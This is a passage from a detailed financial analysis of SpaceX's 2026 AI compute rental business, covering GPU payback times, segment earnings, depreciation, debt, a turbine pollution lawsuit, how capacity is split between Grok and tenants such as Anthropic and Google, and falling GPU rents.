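| Staff, repairs and insurance | $210 | $290 | $170 |
| Interest | $240 | $340 | $200 |
| Left each month | $7,740 | $7,560 | $3,320 |
| Payback on the fee alone | 6.0 months | 8.4 months | 10.9 months |
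| Payback after running costs | 6.5 months | 9.3 months | 12.7 months |

Running costs make little difference, and electricity takes only about 2% of Google's fee. The price of the GPU and the size of the fee matter far more, so Johnsen's claim depends on those two numbers.

The claim holds for Google's contract, with some margin. After running costs, a year's rent would repay about $89,000 per GPU, or $49 million per megawatt. SpaceX's actual costs may not be far below that. If it spends as much on AI in the fourth quarter as in the third, and ends the year with 2 gigawatts as planned, it will have spent about $47 million for each megawatt added in 2026. However, part of this year's spending is for data centers that will open in 2027.

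On its original terms, Anthropic's contract would take slightly more than a year to repay the cost of the data centers, after running costs. This is consistent with Johnsen's statement, which was about new capacity, because most of the GPUs Anthropic first rented were already installed when it signed.

Musk guessed that Nvidia's Rubin chips would rent for $30 to $50 per watt. If that is a yearly figure, it covers most of the range SpaceX already charges, from about $30 per watt in Anthropic's original contract to about $55 in Google's. At the higher cost estimate above, $39 per watt, the chips would pay for themselves in nine to sixteen months. Payback in less than a year would require a yearly rent above $39 per watt, in the upper part of Musk's range.

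The result is similarly mixed for the company as a whole. The AI segment's capital expenditure from January through September 2026 was about $40 billion. Recovering that in a year would take $3.3 billion a month in new rent. The fees due from December, less the $1.25 billion a month Anthropic originally agreed to pay for mostly existing machines, come to between $2.9 billion and $5.2 billion a month, depending on who the unnamed customer is and whether the July business is separate. At that rate, the new rent would cover the spending in 8 to 14 months. This estimate is somewhat too long because the spending includes equipment for Grok and for customers SpaceX had yet to sign. It is also a little too short because some of the capacity due in December depends on fourth-quarter purchases, which the $40 billion excludes.

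All these calculations measure payback from when a customer begins to pay the full fee, but SpaceX pays for much of the equipment months earlier. The Primer Desk reported that at the end of June SpaceX had $12.6 billion of unfinished construction on its books, mostly AI infrastructure not yet in service. That is about four-fifths of what the AI segment spent in the quarter. If chips sit unused for four months for lack of a building, power or a customer, a nine-month payback becomes thirteen months from the day SpaceX paid for them.

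### If the customer leaves after six months

Google must pay the full fee for at least six months, which comes to $50,200 per GPU, almost exactly the lower estimate of what a GPU costs. If that estimate is right, SpaceX would recover all but about $3,600 of the cost of each GPU, after running costs, even if Google left at the first opportunity.

At the higher cost, SpaceX would still have to recover $24,600, about a third of the GPU's purchase price. If it immediately found another customer at $3,500 a month, the bottom of Amazon's reserved range, recovering the rest would take nine more months after running costs, for a total of 15 months instead of nine. If SpaceX used the GPU for Grok instead, it would earn no rent, and recovering the remaining cost would depend on how many people pay for Grok.

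Anthropic's original contract gave SpaceX less protection. Six months at the full fee would have left about $22,000 per GPU unrecovered, more than half the estimated cost. SpaceX charged less during the ramp-up, so it would have recovered even less.

A GPU that has paid for itself after 15 months can still earn money for several years, so the investment would not be a failure. But SpaceX can be confident of a fast payback only on contracts priced as high as Google's. On cheaper contracts, it needs the customer to stay or a new customer to take over at a decent price.

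### The results for 2026

SpaceX's accounts combine the rental business with Grok, X and, since the third quarter, Cursor. Their combined revenue grew faster than their costs, but capital expenditure stayed well above both. The figures below come from SpaceX's prospectus, The Primer Desk, and EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). Third-quarter operating profit is from ABC News, and first-quarter capital expenditure is from Okafor.

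| AI segment, 2026 ($ billion) | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising on X | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Solutions and infrastructure | 0.48 | 2.19 | 7.02 |
| Total revenue | 0.82 | 2.56 | 7.56 |
| Costs and expenses | 3.29 | 3.82 | 7.13 |
| Operating profit or loss | −2.47 | −1.26 | 0.43 |
| Capital expenditure | 7.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 |

SpaceX does not separate rent from the other sales in "Solutions and infrastructure", but it gives enough information to estimate it.

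The new cloud services agreements brought in $1.6 billion in the second quarter, leaving about $0.6 billion for everything else on that revenue line. The Next Web reported that "Customer B" accounted for 19.5% of the company's total revenue. That is $1.52 billion, so Anthropic, as Customer B, paid nearly all of the rent.

Rent came to at least about $5.5 billion in the third quarter, counting Customer B's $5.03 billion and three months of fees from Reflection AI. The other $1.5 billion in solutions and infrastructure revenue came from Grok, X subscriptions, data licenses, Cursor, Google's reduced fees and any customers SpaceX has not named. If subscriptions, licenses and similar sales stayed at $0.6 billion and Cursor contributed nothing, rent was $6.4 billion at most. Rent therefore made up between 73% and 85% of the segment's revenue. The share was probably in the middle of that range,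 since SpaceX named both Cursor and wider use of Grok among the reasons for the growth.

In the second quarter, revenue rose by $1.74 billion from the quarter before and costs by only $0.53 billion, so about 70 cents of each additional dollar, an unusually large share, went toward reducing the loss. Anthropic was starting to use GPUs that xAI had already bought and was powering, so renting them out added few expenses. In the third quarter, revenue rose by $5 billion and costs by $3.3 billion, so only 34 cents of each additional dollar went toward improving the operating result. SpaceX had to install new machines for new business, and it had also taken on Cursor's staff and other expenses.

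The 34-cent figure is a better guide to future growth than the 70-cent figure, because SpaceX can rent out its existing GPUs only once. It may still understate how well the rental business itself does. EconoTimes reports that the filing attributes the rise in costs since 2025 mainly to continued construction of computing infrastructure, but it does not show how much of that infrastructure was for customers and how much was for Grok.

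### Depreciation and adjusted EBITDA

The operating result also depends on how long SpaceX assumes the chips will last. The company spreads the cost of servers and networking equipment evenly over five to six years, and the cost of data center infrastructure over 20 to 25. A GPU that cost $70,000 adds about $1,170 a month to its expenses if SpaceX assumes five years, and about $970 if it assumes six. If the GPU became worthless to customers after three years, the true cost would be about $1,940 a month.

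SpaceX has hundreds of thousands of GPUs, so the number of years over which it writes them off makes a large difference to its reported profit. The servers and networking equipment it owned in June would cost $1.74 billion a quarter over five years and $1.45 billion over six. The difference of about $0.3 billion is two-thirds of the AI segment's operating profit in the third quarter. Over three years, the cost would be $2.9 billion a quarter, enough to turn that profit into a loss of about $0.7 billion or more. These figures are approximate because SpaceX had already written off part of its oldest equipment.

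Five to six years may well be the right estimate of the chips' useful life. The H100s in Colossus date from 2024 and are still rented out, and Musk suggested in August that better software might one day let even an H100 run an AI comparable to a human engineer. But he also called Nvidia's newest design the best available, according to SpaceX's transcript. Customers will pay less for an old chip if a new one does the same work with a fraction of the electricity.

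Depreciation will also rise steeply whatever the assumption. It starts only when equipment goes into service, so the accounts did not yet include any for the $12.6 billion of construction under way in June. The AI segment's capital expenditure was $32.3 billion over the second and third quarters. If most of that went into servers with a life of five years, it will eventually add about $1.5 billion a quarter to the segment's costs. New rent must exceed that amount for the segment's profit to grow.

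SpaceX prefers another measure, adjusted EBITDA. EBITDA is earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization, and SpaceX's adjusted version for its segments also excludes share-based pay, restructuring costs and write-downs. In the second quarter, the AI segment had an operating loss of $1.26 billion but a positive adjusted EBITDA of $1.1 billion. Most of the $2.4 billion difference was depreciation, probably about $2 billion if share-based pay stayed near its first-quarter level of $0.4 billion.

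Adjusted EBITDA shows whether the fees cover the day-to-day costs of running the sites, and in the second quarter they did. But it leaves out depreciation, and equipment is the largest cost for a company that rents it out. Johnsen himself compared spending on GPUs to the cost of goods sold, and a measure of profit that leaves out the cost of goods sold is little help in judging whether a business makes money. If his comparison is right, investors should watch operating profit, which is calculated after depreciation.

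Even operating profit understates what the rents earn, because it also includes the cost of developing Grok. Anthropic's original contract alone would earn an operating profit of about $2.7 billion a quarter, assuming depreciation over five years and the running costs above. The whole segment made $0.43 billion in the third quarter, though Anthropic was already paying more than the original fee. Grok, X and Cursor must therefore have lost more than $2 billion together. On this estimate, the data centers rented to customers are very profitable, and SpaceX spends most of that profit on its own AI.

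### Spending and debt

SpaceX is spending more than the rents bring in, and doing so before it receives them. The Information calculated that the company burned $16 billion in cash in the second quarter, although it had just begun to collect rent from Anthropic. Fortune's *SpaceX revenue surges 92% to $7.8 billion, blowing past Wall Street expectations* (2026) put capital expenditure at a yearly rate of $73.5 billion, compared with the $48.7 billion analysts had expected before the results. AI capital expenditure was 47.5% above expectations, according to Patra and Kapadia's *SpaceX postQ* (2026), and analysts then raised their forecasts of its third-quarter level by 55%.

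This does not refute the claim of a fast payback. A company that doubles its spending every few months will have negative cash flow even if each purchase pays for itself within a year, because the rent from one quarter's purchases arrives after the bills for the next. The cash would come back once SpaceX stopped expanding. But investors cannot yet confirm the claim from the cash flow, and may not be able to for several years.

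Analysts expect spending to keep rising, from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197.4 billion in 2028, according to Gerut, who also reported a projected debt of $350 billion in 2029. At the interest rate on SpaceX's June bonds, that debt would cost about $20 billion a year, about half of the $41.1 billion a year that the contracts were said to bring.

Those forecasts are hard to reconcile with Johnsen's claim. If the roughly $56 billion SpaceX is likely to spend on AI in 2026 brought in at least as much every year afterward, and its 2027 spending did the same, rent could pay for most of what it plans to build in 2028. SpaceX would have little need to borrow hundreds of billions. Analysts must therefore expect slower payback on later purchases, lower rents, or very heavy spending elsewhere. They expect capital expenditure on Starlink and related services to reach $22.8 billion in 2028, but that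 is too little to explain so much debt.

The debt forecast starts from $50.7 billion in 2025, but SpaceX's prospectus lists only $29.1 billion of debt at the end of March 2026, and The Primer Desk found $38.4 billion at the end of June. The forecasters may be counting other liabilities as debt. An increase from the June figure to $350 billion would be ninefold rather than sevenfold.

About $13.3 billion of the June debt came from leases of AI hardware from Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm whose founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board. Formally, SpaceX sells the equipment and rents it back, but its accountants treat the arrangement as a loan, so the equipment stays on SpaceX's books and the payments count as debt. The Primer Desk calculated an interest rate between 9.8% and 14.7%, compared with 5.855% on the bonds, and noted that SpaceX had not explained why it chose this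 form of finance. SpaceX may have had a good reason, such as speed, since it began using the leases before it could sell bonds as a public company.

At 12%, interest on a GPU that cost $70,000 would be $700 a month instead of $340, which would delay the payback on Google's terms by less than two weeks. Interest also reduces the profit left for shareholders, but operating profit leaves it out. SpaceX's leases cost it $327 million in interest in the second quarter, equal to three-quarters of the AI segment's operating profit in the third quarter.

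SpaceX has less freedom to slow down in 2027 than its executives suggest when they call its projects flexible. The second-quarter filing lists almost $28 billion of commitments that SpaceX cannot cancel, mainly for AI infrastructure and for computing capacity it rents from others. According to The Primer Desk, $22.2 billion of that falls due in 2027, the year every customer gains the right to leave. SpaceX has enough cash to cover that amount several times over.

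### Gas turbines and the lawsuit over them

The gas-fired power plants are part of the reason SpaceX can build quickly, but they carry a legal risk that the payback calculation leaves out. Okafor writes that xAI brought in the turbines without getting the standard air-quality permits.

On the assumptions above, electricity for Google's 110,000 GPUs costs about $19 million a month, and the GPUs rent for $920 million a month. Even if turbine power cost twice as much as grid power, SpaceX would be better off paying for it than waiting a month for a grid connection. Any data center builder in a shortage would have the same incentive to install generators first and settle the permits later.

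SpaceX's accounts do not include the harm to people who live near the sites. In April 2026 the NAACP, a US civil rights organization, sued over the turbines under the federal Clean Air Act, arguing that they exposed mostly Black neighborhoods to harmful pollutants. According to The Primer Desk, the NAACP is seeking a court order that could force SpaceX to stop running the turbines that power Colossus II.

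Fines would be a minor expense. The law allows roughly $120,000 a day for each violation, so ten violations lasting a full year would cost less than $500 million, about half of what Google pays in a month. An injunction would be much more serious. Reflection AI's GPUs are at Colossus II, and so were about 105,000 of the GPUs in Anthropic's original agreements. If both customers stopped paying for machines they could not use, SpaceX would lose around $550 million a month on the original terms, and more if Anthropic's expansion is at the same site. SpaceX would also lose the power it needs to train Grok 5.

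A court could choose something less drastic, such as requiring permits and pollution controls while letting the turbines run in the meantime. SpaceX could easily afford that. Even if the controls doubled the cost of electricity, SpaceX would need only about a week longer to recover the cost of a GPU it rents to Google.

By the time SpaceX filed its second-quarter report in August, the federal government had moved to intervene in the case on SpaceX's side and ask the court to dismiss it. That makes an injunction less likely, but the court will decide. A later administration could also withdraw this support during the 20 years or more that SpaceX expects its data center infrastructure to last.

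SpaceX says in its prospectus that its AI data centers depend on water, as well as power and chips, and that shortages could hold back its growth. Electricity is the more pressing problem for now, because GPUs that SpaceX has paid for but cannot power earn nothing while they lose value.

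## Whether renting takes computing power away from Grok

SpaceX does not disclose how it divides its GPUs between customers and its own models. Based on its capacity figures and the contracts, a rough estimate is that customers rented none of the capacity in March 2026 and about half by the end of September. Total capacity grew by 70% in those six months, so SpaceX had only slightly less for its own use at the end than at the start.

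### How fast capacity has grown

| End of | Nameplate capacity (gigawatts) |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 0.4 |
| December 2025 | 0.8 |
| March 2026 | 1.0 |
| June 2026 | 1.4 |
| September 2026 | 1.7 |
| December 2026, projected | 2.5–3 |

The September figure and the projection come from EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). In August, SpaceX expected to end the year with a little over 2 gigawatts. On the 20 October earnings call, Johnsen raised that forecast to between 2.5 and 3 gigawatts and said capacity would be close to 2 gigawatts by the end of October.

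On the same call, Musk gave a matching forecast for chips, saying he expected SpaceX to install about 200,000 GB300s in each remaining month of the year, according to the Chinese text of his remarks in 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors' estimate for Google's GPUs works out at 1.8 kilowatts each. At that rate, 200,000 chips would add nearly 0.4 gigawatts a month, taking SpaceX from 1.7 gigawatts in September to about 2.8 in December.

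His forecast for 2027 is harder to reconcile with the chip count. He was "fairly confident" of adding 10 gigawatts that year, and also expected to keep installing chips at about the same pace. But at 200,000 a month, SpaceX would install 2.4 million chips in a year, and at 1.8 kilowatts each they would draw only 4.3 gigawatts. To reach 10 gigawatts, either the new chips would have to draw more than twice as much power each, or SpaceX would have to install them much faster.

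The expansion is expensive. SpaceX expects capital expenditure of $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter, up to twice the third-quarter level. If AI keeps its share of that spending, the year's AI total will be about $70 billion, compared with $56 billion if the fourth quarter had matched the third. The expansion also requires staff. EconoTimes, citing Business Insider, reports that SpaceX offered employees 20% extra pay for six-week assignments in Memphis or Southaven.

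### How much of it customers rent

The estimate below starts from the number of GPUs in each contract. Anthropic's 220,000 GPUs at Colossus draw about 0.3 gigawatts, according to the company. For every other GPU, the estimate uses 1.8 kilowatts. Where a contract gives a fee but no number of GPUs, as with Reflection AI and Anthropic's later additions, the number is estimated by dividing the fee by the price Google pays per GPU.

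| End of | Installed (GW) | Rented, estimate (GW) | Rented share | Left for SpaceX (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.0 | 0 | 0% | 1.0 |
| June 2026 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 35% | 0.9 |
| September 2026 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 48% | 0.9 |
| December 2026, projected | 2.5–3 | 1.1–1.6 | 38–64% | 0.9–1.9 |

The December range is wide mainly because nobody outside the companies knows whether the July and September contracts are with Anthropic. The September figure assumes that SpaceX had all of Google's GPUs ready on time. It would rise to 54% if Anthropic paid its original, lower price for the GPUs it added over the summer.

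Customers therefore took all the capacity SpaceX added between March and September, and perhaps a little more. Anthropic rented all of Colossus, which has the oldest chips. The 0.9 gigawatts SpaceX kept in September were all at Colossus II, up from about 0.7 gigawatts there in March. So xAI gave up older machines and gained some newer ones, which hurt Grok less than the change in total capacity suggests.

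SpaceX also can't have been using all of the 0.9 gigawatts it had left in September for Grok. That figure is nameplate capacity, which includes idle GPUs, and some of it must have been waiting for customers whose contracts began in October or later.

### What Musk said about Colossus II

When the Anthropic deal became public in May, some commentators concluded that weak demand for Grok had left SpaceX with a lot of spare capacity. Musk rejected this and said Colossus II would serve only Grok and SpaceX's other in-house AI tools, according to eWeek.

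Musk's plan to reserve Colossus II for SpaceX lasted two weeks at most, because by 20 May Anthropic had announced that it would rent chips there as well. eWeek dates the change later, to June, when Reflection AI became the first customer to rent only at Colossus II. Google's GPUs are probably also at Colossus II, since Anthropic had already taken all of Colossus. If so, customers were renting about 0.5 of the site's 1.4 gigawatts by the end of September, or more than a third.

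On the August call, John Hodulik, an analyst at the bank UBS, asked how much of the new capacity SpaceX would have to hold back to train Grok. Musk said "maybe 10%", according to SpaceX's transcript, describing this as a rough number for people building financial models. He expected the share used for training to fall over time. He said far more would go to inference or to customers, but he did not say how he would divide the remaining 90% between them.

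A tenth of SpaceX's computing power could still be plenty for Grok. If SpaceX reaches 13 gigawatts at the end of 2027, a tenth would be 1.3 gigawatts, almost as much as it had in total in June 2026. Musk said in October that SpaceX would build the world's most powerful training cluster by the end of the second quarter of 2027, with 440,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin units. He said it would help Grok become possibly the best model. Even if each unit draws no more power than a GB300, the cluster will need about 0.8 gigawatts.

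By October he had answered the question he left open in August. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that SpaceX aimed to split its computing power "50-50" between its own products and its customers. The two statements are consistent if about 10% goes to training Grok, 40% to running SpaceX's own products, and 50% to customers. On the estimate above, SpaceX was already close to an even split when he spoke.

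Musk left open a change to the even split, telling analysts that Grok Bot, xAI's new AI agent, "may end up being what uses most" of the capacity. A month later he warned engineers not to waste GPUs that customers would pay for. Udinmwen also reported that Musk had sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine, which generates images and video. This is the clearest sign so far of an in-house product losing priority while rental income grew, though a company short of GPUs might have made the same choice even if it rented none out.

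### Why SpaceX had machines to rent

The critics' explanation, that few people use Grok, is only partly right, because Grok has a large audience. The prospectus reported 117 million monthly Grok users, out of 550 million for SpaceX's AI and social media products combined, according to a summary on daily.dev. But a monthly user may ask only one question, so the user count is weak evidence of how many GPUs Grok needs.

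Events after May are better evidence. SpaceX handed over all of Colossus, about 220,000 GPUs, and still released Grok 4.5 in July, after which use of the model tripled. xAI could hardly have managed this if it had needed those GPUs every day, so much of Colossus must have been idle or doing work that could move elsewhere. Saleem went further in *SpaceX Locks Google Into A $920 Million-Per-Month Compute Deal After Anthropic*, writing that xAI was "barely using any compute capacity". This is an overstatement, because xAI was training Grok 5 at Colossus II at the time.

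Part of the reason may be the mix of chips at Colossus. When thousands of GPUs train one model, each works on a share of the data, and all must exchange results before the next step begins. If some GPUs are twice as fast as the others, they spend half their time waiting. An operator can give slower chips less work, but this takes careful engineering and rarely recovers all the lost time. Inference avoids the problem because a small group of identical chips can answer each request alone.

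Saleem attributes the story that xAI moved training to Colossus II for this reason to "anecdotal chatter". Bloomberg's report of mismatched chips and data-link delays makes the story more plausible. xAI did train Grok-3 on Colossus, but Colossus started with 100,000 chips of a single type. The difficulty would have come later, as xAI added newer types.

In the later contracts, however, SpaceX rented out newer chips that it could have used for Grok. Reflection AI rents GB300s, among the newest SpaceX has, and Anthropic took GB200s at the site xAI uses for training.

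SpaceX says it builds fast enough to supply everyone. The estimate partly supports this, since Grok kept roughly the capacity it had. But Grok's competitors were growing. By the end of September, Anthropic had about 0.6 gigawatts from SpaceX, two-thirds as much as SpaceX had kept, and it had other suppliers too. Although renting may not have reduced xAI's computing power, it helped a competitor's grow much faster.

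### Grok Bot, Cursor and the cost of using your own GPUs

Demand for computing power from SpaceX's own products rose sharply in the second half of the year. Grok Bot, launched in August, carries out tasks such as browsing websites, drafting emails and processing invoices. Shotwell said in October that it had reached 800,000 paid weekly users, twice as many as in September, and that businesses were the fastest-growing group. Musk said usage per user was also rising every week.

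By 1 November, a subscriber whose weekly allowance had run out four days early had asked Musk on X to reset it. Musk replied that the cost of serving Grok Bot had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue", Osmonbekov reported. Other subscribers were angry about the new limits, as the title of TechSpot's *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* (2026) indicates.

Musk's complaint suggests that SpaceX had few spare GPUs left. Using an idle GPU for Grok Bot costs SpaceX little more than the electricity, about $170 a month. If a customer is waiting for that GPU, the cost is the lost rent, which at Google's price is $8,360 a month. If the 800,000 subscribers paid an average of $100 a month, which is probably generous, they would bring in $80 million a month, as much as Google pays for fewer than 10,000 GPUs. On those numbers, SpaceX would earn more by renting out any GPUs beyond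 that number than by giving them to Grok Bot, at least until it raised prices or made the agent cheaper to run.

But the limits do not prove that tenants were taking computing power from Grok. Musk may have been comparing subscription revenue with the ordinary cost of the machines. A heavy user of an agent can cost more than the subscription brings in, whoever owns the data center, and other companies have the same trouble. *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which rents computing power from others, has called its own agents, Dots, "compute heavy". Meta wants to make its agent Muse ten times more efficient within a year.

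SpaceX now owns Cursor, so the computing power Cursor needs comes out of SpaceX's half of the split, along with what Grok, Grok Bot and X need.

The size of this load depends on which models Cursor's customers choose. Cursor built its business largely on other companies' models, including Claude, and those companies supply the computing power when programmers use them. When a customer switches to Grok, that work moves to SpaceX's GPUs. SpaceX saves what it would have paid the other developer and gains data on how programmers use Grok, but it has fewer GPUs to rent out. Its plan to expand Grok to "multiple trillions of parameters", which daily.dev also mentions, would add to the load, since larger models generally need more computation for each answer.

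### Grok's releases and its place behind Claude

xAI released new versions of Grok quickly while the rental business was starting up. Grok 4.5 came out in July 2026. On 4 August Musk said Grok 4.6 would probably follow the next week, and it did, on 12 August, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). He expected Grok 4.7 around the beginning of September.

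Releases then seem to have slowed, as Grok 4.8 was still not out on 10 November. Customers were taking over a lot of new capacity that autumn, but xAI was also working on Grok 5, and a large new model usually takes engineers and GPUs away from smaller updates.

Musk's view of Grok's standing also changed. In August he called Grok 4.6 "objectively #1", according to *SpaceX Just Unveiled Grok 4.6* (Terzo, 2026). On 10 November he said Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, the International Business Times UK reported. Anthropic, SpaceX's largest tenant, released Opus 5.5 in September, so both remarks could be true. They suggest, though, that in Musk's opinion Grok lost any lead it had within about three months.

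Grok 5 is the better test, because training a new flagship model takes far more computing power than updating an old one. In November 2025 Musk told investors to expect it in the first quarter of 2026. By August 2026 he was saying it should be out before the end of the year, and in November he predicted that it would pass Opus 5.5 by January or February 2027. SpaceX had apparently not released it by early December, which made it at least eight months late by the original schedule, though not yet late by the August one.

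Renting cannot have caused the first delay, because SpaceX had no tenants before May. It also cannot explain how Grok first fell behind. Claude 4.5, which impressed Musk, came out about ten months before the August call, when xAI was still using its data centers for its own work. xAI's capacity doubled in the second half of 2025, but the added computing power was not enough to put Grok ahead, even though Anthropic was so short of GPUs by May 2026 that it rented them from a competitor.

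xAI has had other problems. All its co-founders except Musk had left by June, eWeek reported, several of them pushed out as the company turned toward coding and agents. Such departures can cost a laboratory research knowledge that GPUs don't replace. xAI also started later than OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and had less experience with the business customers who now pay for much of the industry's output.

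Renting may still have slowed Grok's development since May. xAI might have trained Grok 5 faster, or run more of the small experiments that precede a large training run, with the 0.5 gigawatts that customers were renting at Colossus II in September. Outsiders cannot judge this because SpaceX does not publish how many GPUs xAI's researchers asked for or how many they got. Musk's warning about wasted GPUs suggests that xAI was not making full use of those it had. If so, better engineering would have helped more than additional GPUs.

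SpaceX is not known to have taken back capacity from any customer, although it presents its right to do so as a safeguard for Grok. It had little opportunity in 2026. When it limited Grok Bot in November, the only contract with a named customer that it could cancel was Reflection AI's, which would cover only about 18,000 GPUs if Reflection AI pays the same price per GPU as Google. SpaceX cannot cancel the larger contracts until at least April 2027.

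## How long other AI companies will need to rent

SpaceX's customers rent because they cannot get enough chips, buildings and electricity of their own in time. How long they keep renting depends on whether the world's supply of computing power catches up with demand, and on when the capacity they have ordered elsewhere arrives.

### Musk's argument about memory chips

Musk's case for a long shortage rests on the growth rates he gave on the August call. He said that the output of memory chips grows about 20% a year, while demand grows 200% or more, which means it at least triples. On those figures, the ratio of demand to supply would rise by a factor of at least 2.5 every year. A shortage of memory limits the number of GPUs that Nvidia can sell, because each GPU needs a large amount of very fast memory beside it to hold the model's parameters while it works.

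The supply figure is about right for the memory industry as a whole. Micron, one of the largest memory makers, forecast in December 2025 that the industry would ship around 20% more in 2026. But AI chips use only part of that output, and AI companies can outbid phone and laptop makers for more of it. Suppose AI uses 20 of every 100 memory chips. If output rises to 120 and all the extra chips go to AI, its supply doubles to 40. A second year of 20% growth would raise that by 60%, to 64, and a third by 45%, to about 93. So memory may limit AI less in 2027 than Musk suggested, and more later, unless manufacturers add factories.

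In the first year of that example, the memory available to AI doubles. If the supply of computing power also doubles while demand triples, demand outgrows supply by a factor of only 1.5. If demand doubles too, the shortage does not widen. Musk's conclusion depends heavily on his demand figure, and he gave no source for it.

Anthropic's results partly support the figure. Its revenue rose 46.7% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $17.0 billion, and its spending on computing rose 77.4%, to $9.9 billion (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). If revenue kept growing at that rate, it would more than quadruple in a year. But revenue grew by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, less than the $6.8 billion in the second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter and thought Anthropic would need more computing power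 than the roughly $800 billion worth it had ordered by then.

### What customers pay to avoid waiting

The four contracts, worth $41.1 billion a year, cover roughly 1 gigawatt on the earlier estimates of power per GPU, so customers pay a little over $40 per watt a year. That is within the range of $30 to $50 per watt that Musk guessed Nvidia's Rubin chips would earn. Dividing the $41.1 billion by all 1.4 gigawatts SpaceX had in June gives about $29 per watt, which understates the rent because SpaceX kept much of that capacity for itself.

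Companies that order Rubin chips from other suppliers pay far less. 22V Research (2026), which advises investors, put recent deals with the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda at about $16 million per megawatt a year. Anthropic's original contract with SpaceX cost nearly twice that, and Google's cost more than three times as much. Some of the gap exists because the neocloud contracts are longer, which reduces the owner's risk and allows a lower rent. The rest is a premium for getting the chips without waiting.

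Anthropic described the same gap in its amended registration statement. In the third quarter it used $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. It did not name the supplier, but SpaceX received $5.03 billion from Customer B in the same quarter. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It attributed the loss mainly to the short-term capacity and to $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations.

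A customer in that position has a strong reason to leave once cheaper capacity is available. If SpaceX then had to rent out Rubin chips at $16 per watt a year, a data center that cost $39 per watt would take 29 months to pay for itself, not counting running costs, instead of the nine to sixteen months that Musk's guess implies.

### Rents fell in November

GPU rents rose for much of the autumn and then began to fall. Ornn, a company that compiles an index from completed rentals, recorded the following prices. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) relayed them from the Chinese news agency Cailian Press. The peak prices are calculated from the percentage falls. The B200 and B300 belong to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation before Rubin.

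| GPU | Peak, per hour | Late November, per hour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | About $14.30 (mid-October) | $10.87 | −24% |
| B200 | About $9.95 (8 November) | $9.07 | −8.8% |
| H200 | About $7.77 (11 November) | $6.53 | −16% |

SemiAnalysis told its clients in late November that SpaceX had also lowered its rent for small Blackwell clusters, from about $15–15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–12, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. The new price is roughly what large customers such as Google pay. Small customers had been paying more because they could not find chips elsewhere, and that premium has largely gone.

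SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic would not renew its rental of about 50,000 H200s. This is the first known case of a customer giving capacity back to SpaceX. SpaceX was offering the chips to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market price. Anthropic cannot leave before early April under the terms it filed in October, so these GPUs may be under a shorter arrangement, or SpaceX may have agreed to take them back early.

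SpaceX would lose little income if it found a tenant at that price. It would collect about $183 million a month for the 50,000 GPUs, compared with $193 million at the average rate in Anthropic's original contract. That average included newer chips, so Anthropic may have been paying less than $5 for the H200s. The discount is more useful as a sign of what SpaceX expects rents to be when it hands the chips over.

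Musk answered the reports on 28 November, writing on X that prices were falling for deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer but rising for some tightly connected clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). He and SemiAnalysis agree that prices for small clusters are falling. The H200 cluster is ten times larger than his threshold, so his distinction does not explain its case, but the age of the chips may. Developers want tightly connected clusters mainly to train large models, and they prefer new chips for that.

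A few weeks of lower prices are weak evidence of a glut. In the week to 28 November, the B200's rental price rose 4.7% to $9.52 an hour while the B300's fell to $10.85, and prices for older chips also rose, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Price measures are also rough. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median advertised rate of $3.53 for the H100 in mid-October, against a transaction price of $2.74. At $10.85 an hour, a B300 still earns more than $50 per watt a year, about three times the figure 22V Research gives for Rubin deals.

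More supply is coming, however. Parekh (2026) argues in the newsletter article *AI* that American curbs on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia may free capacity for American developers. SpaceX is also adding capacity. According to 钛媒体's *Anthropic要跑？*, the Japanese bank Nomura estimated that SpaceX had become Nvidia's largest customer and would take 20% to 40% of its NVL72 racks, which each hold 72 GPUs, in 2027. That could prolong other companies' need to rent by leaving them fewer racks to buy. But if SpaceX reaches 10 gigawatts in 2027 and rents out half, it will need tenants for three to five times as much capacity as in December 2026.

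### Google: a small part of a large fleet

Google can afford to build its own computing capacity but lacks the time. In February 2026 its parent company, Alphabet, forecast capital expenditure of $175 billion to $185 billion for the year. At $70,000 each, the 110,000 GPUs that Google rents from SpaceX would cost $7.7 billion, or a little over two weeks of Alphabet's forecast capital expenditure.

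The 0.2 gigawatts Google rents from SpaceX also adds only about 1.5% to its capacity, if SemiAnalysis is right that Google had built about 13 gigawatts of data centers by 2026. Google could replace that by finishing one large site a few months early. It could also easily use the rented GPUs if demand for Gemini Enterprise keeps rising, and Musk's claim that Google wants more capacity suggests that this may happen.

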